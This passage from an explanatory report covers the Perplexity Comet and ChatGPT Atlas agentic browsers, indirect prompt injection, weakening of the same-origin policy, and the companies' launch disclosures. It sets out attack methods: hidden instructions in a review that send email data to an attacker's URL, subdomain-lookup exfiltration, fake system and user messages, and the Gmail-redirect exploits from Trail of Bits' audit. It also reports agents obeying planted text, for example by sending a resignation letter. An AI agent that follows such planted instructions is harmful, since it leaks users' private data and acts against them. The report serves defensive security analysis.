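# Agentic web browsers and their launch disclosures: Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas

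## What an agentic browser does and why its features add up to a risk

An agentic browser is a web browser whose built-in AI can open pages, click, type and complete tasks for the user. For example, a user can ask it in ordinary language to buy the ingredients for a recipe, and it works through a shop's pages on its own, whereas a conventional browser displays the pages and leaves the shopping to the user. It does this in the same program that holds the user's bookmarks, history and logged-in sessions. In a logged-in session, a site treats the browser as the user, usually because of a cookie, a small piece of data that the site stored in the browser at login and that the browser sends back with every request.

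Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released the agentic browser Comet on 9 July 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025), it went first to subscribers of a $200-a-month plan, and people on a waiting list were to get it over the summer. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) reports that an Android version arrived in November.

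OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025. Free and paying users could use the browser, but only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got agent mode, which let ChatGPT act in the browser instead of only answering questions (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that it would retire Atlas, and did so on 9 August. Its agent features moved to other OpenAI products. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to a new ChatGPT desktop app and a ChatGPT extension for Google's Chrome browser. The app contains a browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and a second browser runs on OpenAI's servers (The Next Web, *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026). Comparable products on the market in October 2026 include Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome and the browser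 Dia, all of which Iqbal lists with Comet in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026).

### From request to click

The part of an agentic browser that interprets requests is a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. It cannot press a button. Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call the harness, connects it to the browser in a loop:

1. The user types a request.
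2. The harness captures the current page, as text, as a screenshot or as both.
3. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and the captured page, and sends it to the model.
4. The model returns an action, such as a click on a particular button.
5. The harness performs the action in the browser, a new page loads, and the loop starts again at step 2 until the task is finished.

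When the harness sends a page to the model as text, it usually numbers the elements. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives an example from a company that builds a browser agent. A form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes up more than 100 lines of page code but only two lines in the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. The tree gives the text box a reference number, 39, and the model fills in the field by returning a command to type text into element 39. With a screenshot, the model has to give the position on the screen instead.

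OpenAI did not publish which method Atlas used. Vardanyan's tests in October 2025 suggested that it used screenshots, because the agent kept missing the small day cells in calendar widgets. But *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), a University of Washington study of seven products, found that agent mode could also read passwords that appeared on screen only as dots. A screenshot would not contain those passwords, so by early 2026 Atlas probably combined the two methods.

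In step 5, the agent acts with the user's identity. The security firm Trail of Bits examined several unnamed agentic browsers for *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) and found that they automatically reuse the user's cookies for requests that the agent starts. A mail provider or bank therefore receives the same credentials whether the agent or the user clicks.

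### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into a model's prompt and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or developer. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, for instance telling a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules. In indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Indirect injection matters most for browsers, because the person typing is normally the victim and the attacker only needs to write instructions on a page that the agent will load.

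The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules. Prompt injection makes the user's own tool act against them, whereas a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the developer.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a website's form, such as the field for a name, and the website runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent protection, because a model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, coded as numbers) and calculates which token is likely to come next. The UK's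 National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the centre who thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

Developers can put markers around the page text and train the model to disregard commands between them. This helps, but the markers are tokens like the rest, and the right wording may overcome the model's learned tendency to ignore such commands. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), examined the open-source agent Browser Use and found that its standing instructions did not even warn the model about injection. Browser Use also put the page's code at the end of the prompt, where models tend to give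 text extra weight.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction on a page would not work, because many tasks require following such instructions, as in a recipe or a colleague's email about how to file an expense claim. The model has to judge which instructions the user would endorse, and the attacker writes text to mislead that judgement.

An experiment by Iqbal suggests how much the mixing of texts matters. Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 captured copies of real webpages. When a conventional planner gave the model the whole page at once, 73.1% of the attacks got through. A different planner gave the model one page element at a time, so that the text of one element could not influence the decision about another. With that planner, 12.8% got through, and those only led to a request for the user's consent. Iqbal designed both the defence and the test, and the conventional planner was a research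 baseline, not Comet or Atlas. Still, the gap is large, and the defence does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

Opinions differ on how much a partial defence is worth. Willison calls a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security, and Vardanyan rejects even a 1% failure rate for an agent with access to banking and email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate but which defenders can make harder and more expensive. The sceptics are more convincing where a single successful attack can empty an account, because an attacker can post the same text on a thousand pages at almost no cost. For low-stakes tasks, OpenAI's comparison is reasonable.

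### Why the same-origin policy no longer contains a hostile page

People can ordinarily visit a hostile website without it reading their email, mainly because of the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another website's data. The policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. An origin consists of three parts of a page's address: the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number. When a script on one page tries to read data belonging to another, the browser compares the two origins and refuses access unless all three parts match. The http and https versions of the same page therefore count as different origins.

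The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user, who may read a bank balance in one tab and type it into a form in the next. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this distinction between automated transfers, which the policy exists to stop, and manual ones, which the user has authorised. An agent falls between the two because it is software that the browser allows to act as freely as the user. What it reads on one site stays in its interaction history, the running record that goes into each prompt, and it can write this into a form on another site. The browser does not block the transfer because no script has crossed an origin.

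A hostile page that cannot read the user's mail can therefore instruct the agent to read it. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker can trick it into using authority that the attacker lacks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such a browser the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. That resistance is a tendency of the model, whereas code enforces a rule every time.

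Data can cross between sites even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that displays a second site in a frame, as many pages do with advertisements and payment forms. The user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box. If the agent includes the framed site in its summary, the outer site obtains text that its own scripts could not have read.

Agentic browsers weaken other web defences in a similar way. Websites strip executable code from visitors' comments, but Iqbal points out that an injection is plain prose and so passes through. Browsers also require a click before certain operations and show the site's address for the person to check, but these precautions do little when software does the clicking.

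### The lethal trifecta and two further criteria

Willison's June 2025 essay attributed the danger to a combination of three capabilities, which he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data to an attacker. Sending out private data like this is called exfiltration. An agent can do it just by loading a web address with the data added to the end, because the attacker can then read the address in the server's log. Willison was writing mainly about people who assemble their own assistants from separate tools, but an agentic browser includes all three capabilities in one installation.

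Two further criteria cover harm that does not involve theft. The first is the power to take consequential actions, such as buying, sending, deleting or transferring money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guideline that builds on the trifecta, groups such actions with external communication. Separating them is clearer because an attacker can do damage through an action without receiving any data. The second criterion is memory that lasts between sessions, which means an instruction or false statement that the agent reads today can affect a task next month. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, lists both consequential actions and the handling of memory among the security concerns for agents.

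Comet and Atlas met all five criteria.

| Criterion | Comet | Atlas, in agent mode | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Reads pages as the logged-in user receives them; at launch, the assistant also had access to open tabs | Worked in sites where the user was logged in | SiliconANGLE; Roesner and Kohlbrenner; OpenAI |
| Untrusted content | Reads webpages, including frames from other sites | Read webpages and emails, including frames from other sites | Roesner and Kohlbrenner; OpenAI |
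| A way to send data out | Follows links and fills in forms | Opened tabs, clicked and typed into forms | Iqbal; Roesner and Kohlbrenner; OpenAI |
| Consequential actions | Can complete a purchase with saved card details | Could order groceries and send email | Iqbal; OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Lasting memory | Saves chats and draws on them in other tabs | Had ChatGPT's memory and optional "browser memories" of visited sites | Roesner and Kohlbrenner; OpenAI |

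Several entries in the table rest on tests from January and February 2026, and the products changed over time. In those tests, Comet did not read a second tab that held a different site. The two browsers also differed in how much they left to the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, contrasts Comet, which carries on by itself once the user has started it, with OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, which had approval steps. OpenAI designed agent mode to ask before making a purchase or sending an email, among other safeguards. The table records what an attacker could try to use. It does not give success rates, which depend on the model and on those safeguards.

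### Taking one part away

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the reviews of a kettle. An attacker has posted a review containing hidden instructions to open the user's webmail, copy the subject line of the newest message and load a URL on the attacker's server with that line added to the end. The agent reads the review, opens the webmail, where the user's cookie logs it in, and loads the URL. The attacker now has the subject line, which might contain a login code.

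Removing the agent's access to private data stops the theft at the webmail. An agent that runs without the user's cookies gets a login page and finds nothing to copy. Atlas had a similar option, logged-out mode, which let the agent browse without the user's existing sessions. Trail of Bits recommends such isolation but admits that it removes much of the convenience that draws people to these browsers. Isolation also doesn't protect the conversation, so anything the user has typed to the assistant can still leak.

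Removing the untrusted content keeps the hidden passage from reaching the model. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages only from trusted senders. This is much harder for a browser, because even a reputable site's pages can contain content from others, like the kettle review on the shop's own page. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and 66 third parties on the median site among the top thousand.

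The last option is to close every route by which data can leave, so that the agent can read the review and the subject line but cannot send the subject line anywhere. Some of these routes are unusual. Trail of Bits got data out of browsers that permitted only approved domains by having the agent look up a non-existent subdomain of Wikipedia whose name included the stolen word. The firm proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. Once a conversation contains material from one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin, and once it contains material from two, it could send none. This would have protected the subject line, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then ordering from the cheaper one, which is the kind of task these products are built to do.

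Meta allows tasks that need all three parts if a person approves the agent's actions or an equally reliable check takes the person's place. Meta concedes that the weak point is a user who confirms without reading.

Preventing data theft does not prevent other harms. The hidden review can still make the agent praise a bad kettle. In one of Trail of Bits' attacks, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the browser was silently logged in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. OpenAI published a case where its own test attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. Restricting the agent to trusted addresses would not have prevented this, since the chief executive would be on the list. Memory can prolong the damage. The University of Washington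 researchers found that some agents mixed information from different sites, probably while compressing stored data, so a planted sentence may reappear later with no sign of its source.

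## What Perplexity and OpenAI said when they launched

### Comet from July to early October 2025

Perplexity introduced Comet on 9 July 2025 with a blog post about saving time. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Takes on Google With AI-Powered Browser Comet* quotes the company's promise to turn a whole browsing session into one interaction, "collapsing complex workflows into fluid conversations". Hawley, who writes about AI for business readers, quotes chief executive Aravind Srinivas on the aim of building "accurate and trustworthy AI". In context, this promise seems to be about good answers and to have little to do with security.

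Journalists passed on a reassurance about privacy. In *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’*, Johnivan (2025) wrote that the browser rested on "a foundation of privacy" because Comet stores data on the user's computer and Perplexity avoids personal information when it trains its AI model. He recommended Comet to people who value anonymity. This reassurance is hard to reconcile with what Srinivas had told a podcast. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Srinivas said Perplexity wanted a browser partly to "get data even outside the app to better understand you", and that it might use the resulting profiles to show advertisements.

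Storing Comet's data locally also does little to protect against prompt injection, because the agent can still reach the user's mail through the logged-in session.

Johnivan and SiliconANGLE describe Comet's features and privacy but mention neither attacks nor any warning from Perplexity about planted instructions. SiliconANGLE presents the assistant's ability to read open tabs as a convenience that saves users from copying text into the sidebar. Perplexity may still have given a warning. Gend's *Perplexity Comet Security*, a company's guide to the browser, refers to a privacy and security FAQ that Perplexity published for Comet, and a journalist on a launch-day deadline could easily have ignored such a page.

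By August Perplexity was also offering Comet to companies. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* quotes Perplexity as promising them a browser that combined "enterprise-grade security, powerful AI capabilities, and intuitive user experiences". The phrase does not appear in the reports of the July launch, so it would be unfair to treat it as a promise to every Comet user. "Enterprise-grade security" also has no agreed technical meaning. Geekflare reports that for business customers, Comet worked with a company's existing security protocols and single sign-on (one login for all of a company's systems), and that IT staff could manage permissions centrally.

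The AI Agent Index surveyed deployed agents, and its web entry *Comet* lists compliance with SOC 2 (an auditing standard for how a company protects customer data), the EU's data protection law and the rules for handling payment cards. A company can comply with all three and still sell an agent that obeys instructions on a hostile page, because none of them tests for that. The journalist at Tom's Hardware compared the phrase "enterprise-grade security" to "military-grade encryption" and called it a red flag. He had good reason to be sceptical, because the browser maker Brave had just made Comet follow instructions in a Reddit post, and the security firm Guardio had got it to buy a watch from a fake shop.

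Perplexity therefore knew of working attacks well before it made Comet free on 2 October. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying of the flaw Brave had found, "This vulnerability is fixed." The spokesperson credited the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its cooperation with Brave. Publicity for the free release instead used the slogan "The internet is better on Comet" and pitched the browser as a way to restore curiosity to an internet full of advertisements and click funnels, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity’s Comet Browser Now Available to All*.

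PPC Land's article is about Comet's security problems, but it mentions no warning with the free release. As in July, Perplexity may have published one that reporters did not mention. A prominent warning would have been more useful in October than in July, because anyone could now download the browser, including the millions who had joined the waitlist.

### OpenAI's launch post for Atlas

OpenAI put a warning in the announcement itself. Towards the end of its post of 21 October 2025, after the description of the features, OpenAI gave four examples of safeguards in agent mode:

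- The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions.
- It could not reach other apps on the computer or the computer's file system.
- It would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure that the user was watching.
- The user could run it in logged-out mode, which limited its access to private data and its ability to act as the user on websites.

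The limits on code, files and other apps would stop an injected agent from installing malicious software on the computer. They don't protect the user's email, which the agent could read and forward through a webmail site. To prevent that, an Atlas user had to rely on the pause, which only helps if the user notices that something is wrong, or choose logged-out mode, which doesn't require vigilance.

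According to OpenAI's help page, which Willison (2025) quoted on launch day, ChatGPT could not use saved passwords or autofill data in agent mode. Although Atlas had a lasting memory, agent mode could neither read nor write ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT to ask before "many important actions", and that users could interrupt it or take over at any time. The promise about passwords covered only the browser's password store, not the masked passwords on webpages that agent mode could read.

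After listing its safeguards, OpenAI described indirect prompt injection without using the term. It wrote that agents "are susceptible to hidden malicious instructions" in places such as a webpage or an email, which could lead to data theft from sites where the user was logged in or to actions the user never intended. OpenAI said it had spent thousands of hours on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and had designed its safeguards so that it could adapt them quickly to new attacks. But it conceded that the safeguards "will not stop every attack". For details, it referred readers to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a July safety report on an earlier agent that worked in a remote browser.

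OpenAI advised users to weigh the trade-offs when deciding what information to give the agent, use logged-out mode to reduce their exposure, and monitor what the agent did. It promised to keep looking for vulnerabilities and to patch those it found. The weekend after the launch, it also published tips on Instagram about prompt injection, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025).

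Other parts of the launch worked against this warning. OpenAI invited new users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history when they first opened Atlas. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI also offered them higher ChatGPT usage limits for seven days if they made Atlas their default browser and kept it as the default. People who accept such an offer will tend to be logged in to all the sites they use. One example in the launch post was a work task in which ChatGPT would read through a team's past documents, research competitors and write a brief. Researching competitors means opening unvetted sites while the agent has confidential documents in its prompt, so the agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Following the warning would have meant avoiding a use that OpenAI recommended a few paragraphs earlier.

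OpenAI was more specific about privacy than Perplexity seems to have been. By default it did not train its models on what people browsed, and users could hide individual sites from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar. OpenAI also said, according to Axios, that Atlas was not supposed to retain sensitive information such as medical records or banking details. But Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Washington Post that in her testing Atlas memorised queries about reproductive health services and the name of a real doctor. OpenAI responded that it had improved its systems. One tester's experience cannot show how often this happened, but it does show that OpenAI's assurance described how it intended Atlas to behave.

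OpenAI's documentation for business customers recommended caution with Atlas where heightened security controls were necessary, "such as regulated, confidential, or production data" (quoted in Giskard, 2025). Giskard, a firm that tests AI systems, reads this as explicit advice against using Atlas in regulated settings. The wording is milder than that, though much more cautious than "enterprise-grade security". Giskard adds that OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO certifications did not yet cover Atlas.

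### The statements of 22 October

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a long post on X the day after Atlas launched. Willison (2025) reproduced large parts of it in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey named prompt injection as a risk and said attackers might try anything from biasing the agent's opinion while it shops to stealing private data from email or login credentials. For the launch, he wrote, OpenAI had done extensive red-teaming, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, added overlapping guardrails, and built new systems to detect and block attacks. He cautioned that prompt injection still "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend a lot of time and money trying to get past these defenses.

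Stuckey gave users much more advice than the launch post did. OpenAI recommended logged-out mode whenever a task did not require the user's accounts. It said the logged-in agent was best suited to "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". Stuckey's example of a fairly safe task was adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and a riskier one was the request to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

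Those two requests differ partly in how much the agent has to decide for itself. An instruction to open the user's mail is out of place when the task is to put flour and eggs in a cart, so both the model and a watching user may detect it. If the task is to do whatever the emails require, the agent is supposed to follow instructions in emails, and a planted one looks much like the others.

Stuckey also explained the pause on sensitive sites, which he called watch mode. Atlas would alert the user that the site was sensitive and require them to keep the tab active, and the agent would stop if they switched to another tab. When Nolan (2025) asked OpenAI for comment for *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, the company referred her to Stuckey's post. In December, OpenAI still did not expect the threat of prompt injection to disappear soon, according to eWeek's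 *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

Perplexity's security team published its own post, "Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet", on the same Wednesday. PPC Land quotes its central admission that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry" and will require continued innovation and collaboration. The post came fifteen weeks after Comet's first release, twenty days after its free release, and one day after Brave published a new attack, this time on Comet's screenshot feature.

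The admission was accurate, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes much the same view of current models. But the phrase "across the industry" gives users little information about Comet itself. PPC Land criticises Perplexity for never publishing a roadmap showing which flaws it had fixed and which remained. Perplexity had also not always treated such reports as a shared industry problem. The security firm LayerX says that in late August Perplexity had dismissed its report of data theft through a crafted link as having "no security impact".

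| | Perplexity at Comet's releases | Perplexity's security post | OpenAI's launch post for Atlas | Stuckey's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 July and 2 October 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Audience | Subscribers and people on the waitlist, then the general public | Readers of the company's blog | Anyone considering Atlas | Users of X, and reporters who asked OpenAI |
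| Prompt injection described? | No mention in press reports | Yes, by name | Yes, as "hidden malicious instructions" | Yes, by name |
| Called unsolved? | No mention in press reports | Yes | No, but safeguards "will not stop every attack" | Yes |
| Figures | None in press reports | None in press reports | Thousands of hours of red-teaming, but no attack success rate | None in the passages that Willison quotes |
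| Advice to users | None in press reports | None in press reports | Weigh what to share, use logged-out mode, monitor the agent | Log the agent out unless it needs an account; otherwise give it narrow tasks on very trusted sites |
| Source | Johnivan; SiliconANGLE; PPC Land | PPC Land | OpenAI | Willison |

OpenAI clearly did better than Perplexity on timing and advice. Some of the gap may come from the evidence, since OpenAI's post survives in full, while Perplexity's words come from journalists who chose what to quote. OpenAI also launched later, after two months of public demonstrations against Comet, and would have looked careless had it ignored them. Both companies did worst on figures. "Thousands of hours" measures effort, but a user deciding whether to give the agent access to a bank account would want to know how often attacks succeeded. A developer could publish such numbers at launch,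 as Anthropic had done in August with its Chrome extension.

### Whether a warning is enough

On the day of the launch, Willison had asked for a deep explanation of how Atlas resisted prompt injection. The risks of browser agents still felt "insurmountably high" to him, and as far as he could tell, the main defence was to expect the user to watch agent mode at all times. He later added a note that Stuckey had provided the explanation. His remaining complaint was that the launch post had mostly relied on the system card of an older product to answer his biggest question.

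OpenAI described agent mode as the earlier ChatGPT agent made faster and native to Atlas, so whatever resistance to attacks the model had learned would presumably carry over. The earlier agent worked in a remote browser that started without the user's logged-in sessions, whereas Atlas put the agent in the user's own browser, where those sessions were. Attacks may have succeeded about as often in both products, but a successful one would probably do more harm in Atlas.

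The larger disagreement is about who should make security decisions. OpenAI argued that controls let people match the risk to the task, and Willison agreed about logged-out mode. He called it "very smart" and compared it to how he lets coding agents operate a browser that has none of his logins. He objected to logged-in mode, where OpenAI asked users to judge which sites and tasks were safe. He argued that experience has shown many times that this is an unfair burden on almost any user.

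Stuckey's advice to keep to "very trusted sites" is difficult to apply because users will think of large shops and mail providers, where strangers can also write. A stranger can post on a shop's pages, as with the kettle review, or send an email to the user's inbox. Stuckey evidently understood this, because his example of a risky request was about email. His advice to keep tasks narrow is sounder and easier to follow.

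George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that users can easily import all their passwords and browsing history from Chrome, and he doubted that people who do so are "really opting in knowingly". Srini Devadas of MIT, who also spoke to Nolan, said that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, but that if an attacker tricks it, "it is as if you were tricked". If he is right, a better warning would help only a little, because users would still have to choose between a useful agent and a safe one.

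Watch mode was supposed to relieve users of part of this burden by making them look at the right moment. Willison compared it to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. He tried it on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online banking site. Atlas didn't trigger watch mode on either site, and it kept navigating after he had switched to another application.

Willison's test was an informal trial by one person on the product's second day, and he did not claim it was more than that. OpenAI may have chosen not to apply watch mode to GitHub, which is outside the one category named in the launch post. Its absence on the bank's site is harder to explain, because financial institutions were OpenAI's own example. Perhaps Atlas did not recognise the bank, or perhaps the feature was not working that day. Either way, the result is arguably worse for the user than having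 no watch mode, since someone who has read that the agent will pause at a bank may feel free to look away.

Stuckey's better argument was OpenAI's rapid response. OpenAI ran the service centrally and had built systems to identify and block attack campaigns as it became aware of them. Willison liked this a lot. A central operator can look for new attack patterns across all its users, so a successful attack should work only briefly. The people it hits before OpenAI reacts still lose their data. Willison was less impressed by the assurance of "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, because he worried it would give people a false sense of security if a determined attacker could still get through them all.

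Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. He argued that society had to adapt along with the technology, and that this included everyone understanding responsible use. But Willison thinks the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that viruses have been better controlled on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do. If he is right, the history of viruses is a reason to favour restrictions such as logged-out mode over education.

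The two men also differed on the long-term goal. Stuckey wanted users to be able to trust the agent like their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". Willison replied that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because a friend who abused that trust would face social consequences, which a model does not. But he credited OpenAI with understanding the problem and investing seriously in protections, and he expected the following months to show how well they worked.

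### How outsiders judged the documentation

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* checked what developers had published about 30 agents against a fixed list of 45 questions, using public information up to 31 December 2025. Eight of the questions concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), the types of risk the developer evaluated, the results of internal evaluations, outside testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, these eight questions called for 240 answers, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

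The researchers filled in four of the eight fields for Comet. Perplexity had described safeguards against prompt injection, had named it as a risk it tested for, and ran a bug bounty programme. Outsiders had also reported incidents. The researchers found nothing on sandboxing, internal evaluation results, outside testing or benchmarks, and they found no general AI safety framework from Perplexity. They concluded that Comet combined the highest level of autonomy in the Index with "minimal safety disclosure".

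The researchers marked these gaps in Comet's entry "none found" because they reserve "none" for a confirmed absence. Perplexity had in fact hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before the launch, but the public learned of it only when Trail of Bits published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* on 20 February 2026. The entry was therefore accurate about what Perplexity had disclosed, but it left out this testing. The researchers had given every developer four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

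The AI Agent Index lists Atlas as a browser agent, separate from ChatGPT Agent. Only four of the 30 products in the Index had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. By this count, OpenAI had documented the earlier agent but not Atlas, which supports Willison's complaint about the launch post. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, argues that developers need to evaluate the agent itself because behaviour critical to safety emerges from its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model.

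The Cambridge announcement also describes browser agents as the worst category for missing safety information, with 64% of the answers blank. They are no longer the worst in the current version of the paper, which gives 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise agents, the tools that businesses use to automate office work. Both figures for browser agents cover only five products. The researchers read documents and did not test any agents, so a product that scored well could still follow planted instructions.

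The advisory firm Gartner, which many large companies consult on technology purchases, went further than either developer in a report titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* names Comet and Atlas as examples and quotes the analysts' instruction that heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner objected that the default settings "prioritize user experience over security" and meant the block to last until companies could manage the risks adequately.

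Besides prompt injection, Gartner's analysts worried about agents that reason badly and make expensive mistaken purchases, browsers that hand over credentials on a phishing site, and employees who tell the browser to complete their cybersecurity training for them. These warnings are professional judgement, and the press accounts of them contain no test results. Gartner's advice avoids Willison's objection about the burden on users, because an employer with security staff makes the decision once for everybody. OpenAI advised business customers to be cautious with confidential data. That leaves more room for trials, but an employer who follows this advice has to keep the agent away from such data, which is difficult when the browser works in whatever accounts an employee has open.

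## What was tested before launch and when it was published

### The audit of Comet

Perplexity knew about weaknesses in Comet before its release. Trail of Bits audited the browser's assistant in April 2025, about three months before the release, but did not publish its account until ten months after the tests.

The auditors began with a threat model, a map of where a system keeps its data and how an attacker could get at it. They divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's computer, which held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two zones and could fetch web content, control the browser and search the browsing history. Text from a hostile page could therefore enter a session on the servers and lead to an action on the user's computer using the user's cookies.

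Working from this map, the auditors found four techniques for injecting instructions:

- **Summarization instructions:** The page contains directions for summarising it. The assistant often followed them, presumably because the user had asked for a summary.
- **Fake security mechanisms:** The page presents the attacker's request as a safety check, such as a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep out bots).
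- **Fake system instructions:** The page contains text laid out to look like instructions from the system itself.
- **Fake user requests:** The page contains text laid out to look like a message from the user.

Fake system instructions and fake user requests work because a model cannot reliably tell who wrote which part of its prompt.

The auditors built five exploits from these techniques, some of which combined two. The result was the same each time. A user asked Comet to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail content to the attacker's server. In four of the five exploits, the data took this route:

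1. The assistant reads the attacker's page, which tells it to fetch one or more further pages before it can finish.
2. One of those addresses belongs to the attacker but redirects the browser to Gmail, where the user's cookies log it in.
3. The assistant takes in the emails as if they were part of the material it had to process.
4. It sends the collected text to another address on the attacker's server, supposedly to complete the summary or pass the check.

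Because of the redirect, the instructions only need to name the attacker's own addresses, so a filter that looked for suspicious mentions of Gmail in the page text would find none. The user's request does not look suspicious either, since summarising a page is a very common request for such a browser.

The fifth exploit used two pages. The first contained a fake user message that asked the assistant to summarise the second page and authorised the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site. The second page directed the assistant to Gmail. Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, in which an attacker uses limited access to gain greater rights.

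One exploit worked only when its fake system warning contained typos, which the auditors had left in by accident. When they corrected the typos, Comet's assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. This suggests that Comet's resistance depended on superficial features of the text, and that a tester who tried only the corrected version would have wrongly ruled out the attack.

Trail of Bits does not report how often the exploits worked. Its account shows that the theft was possible, and Perplexity acted on that finding.

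Based on the audit, the firm made five recommendations for any company that builds AI into a product. Developers should map trust boundaries and data flows before release, and keep the system's instructions, the user's input and outside content at separate levels of trust. They should regularly attack their product with a library of known injection techniques, and give the agent only the permissions its main function requires. They should also validate and monitor what goes into the model as they would any other untrusted input. Separating levels of trust is the hardest of these to do with current models.

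Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the same account that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits reports no retest and refers readers to Perplexity's own publications for the fixes, so Perplexity is the only source for the claim. It may well be true of the five exploits, but Perplexity had probably blocked particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. Soon after the launch, Brave got Comet to obey instructions hidden in a page that the user had asked it to summarise, the same situation Trail of Bits had tested in April.

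A company has good reason to keep an audit secret before a launch, because working exploits would help attackers. That reason is much weaker once the company has fixed the flaws, as Perplexity says it had by July. Perplexity could then have told users, without technical detail, that an outside firm had got Comet to leak a Gmail inbox when asked for a summary. Users would have learned that a harmless request could expose their email, and researchers would have known which fixes to check.

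### The system card that Atlas relied on

OpenAI published its main test results in the ChatGPT agent system card on 17 July 2025, the day it released the agent. It referred readers to the card in the Atlas launch post three months later. ChatGPT agent was a new model related to OpenAI's o3. It combined a research tool with the abilities of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that used a remote browser, and could also run code in a terminal and read from connected services such as Google Drive.

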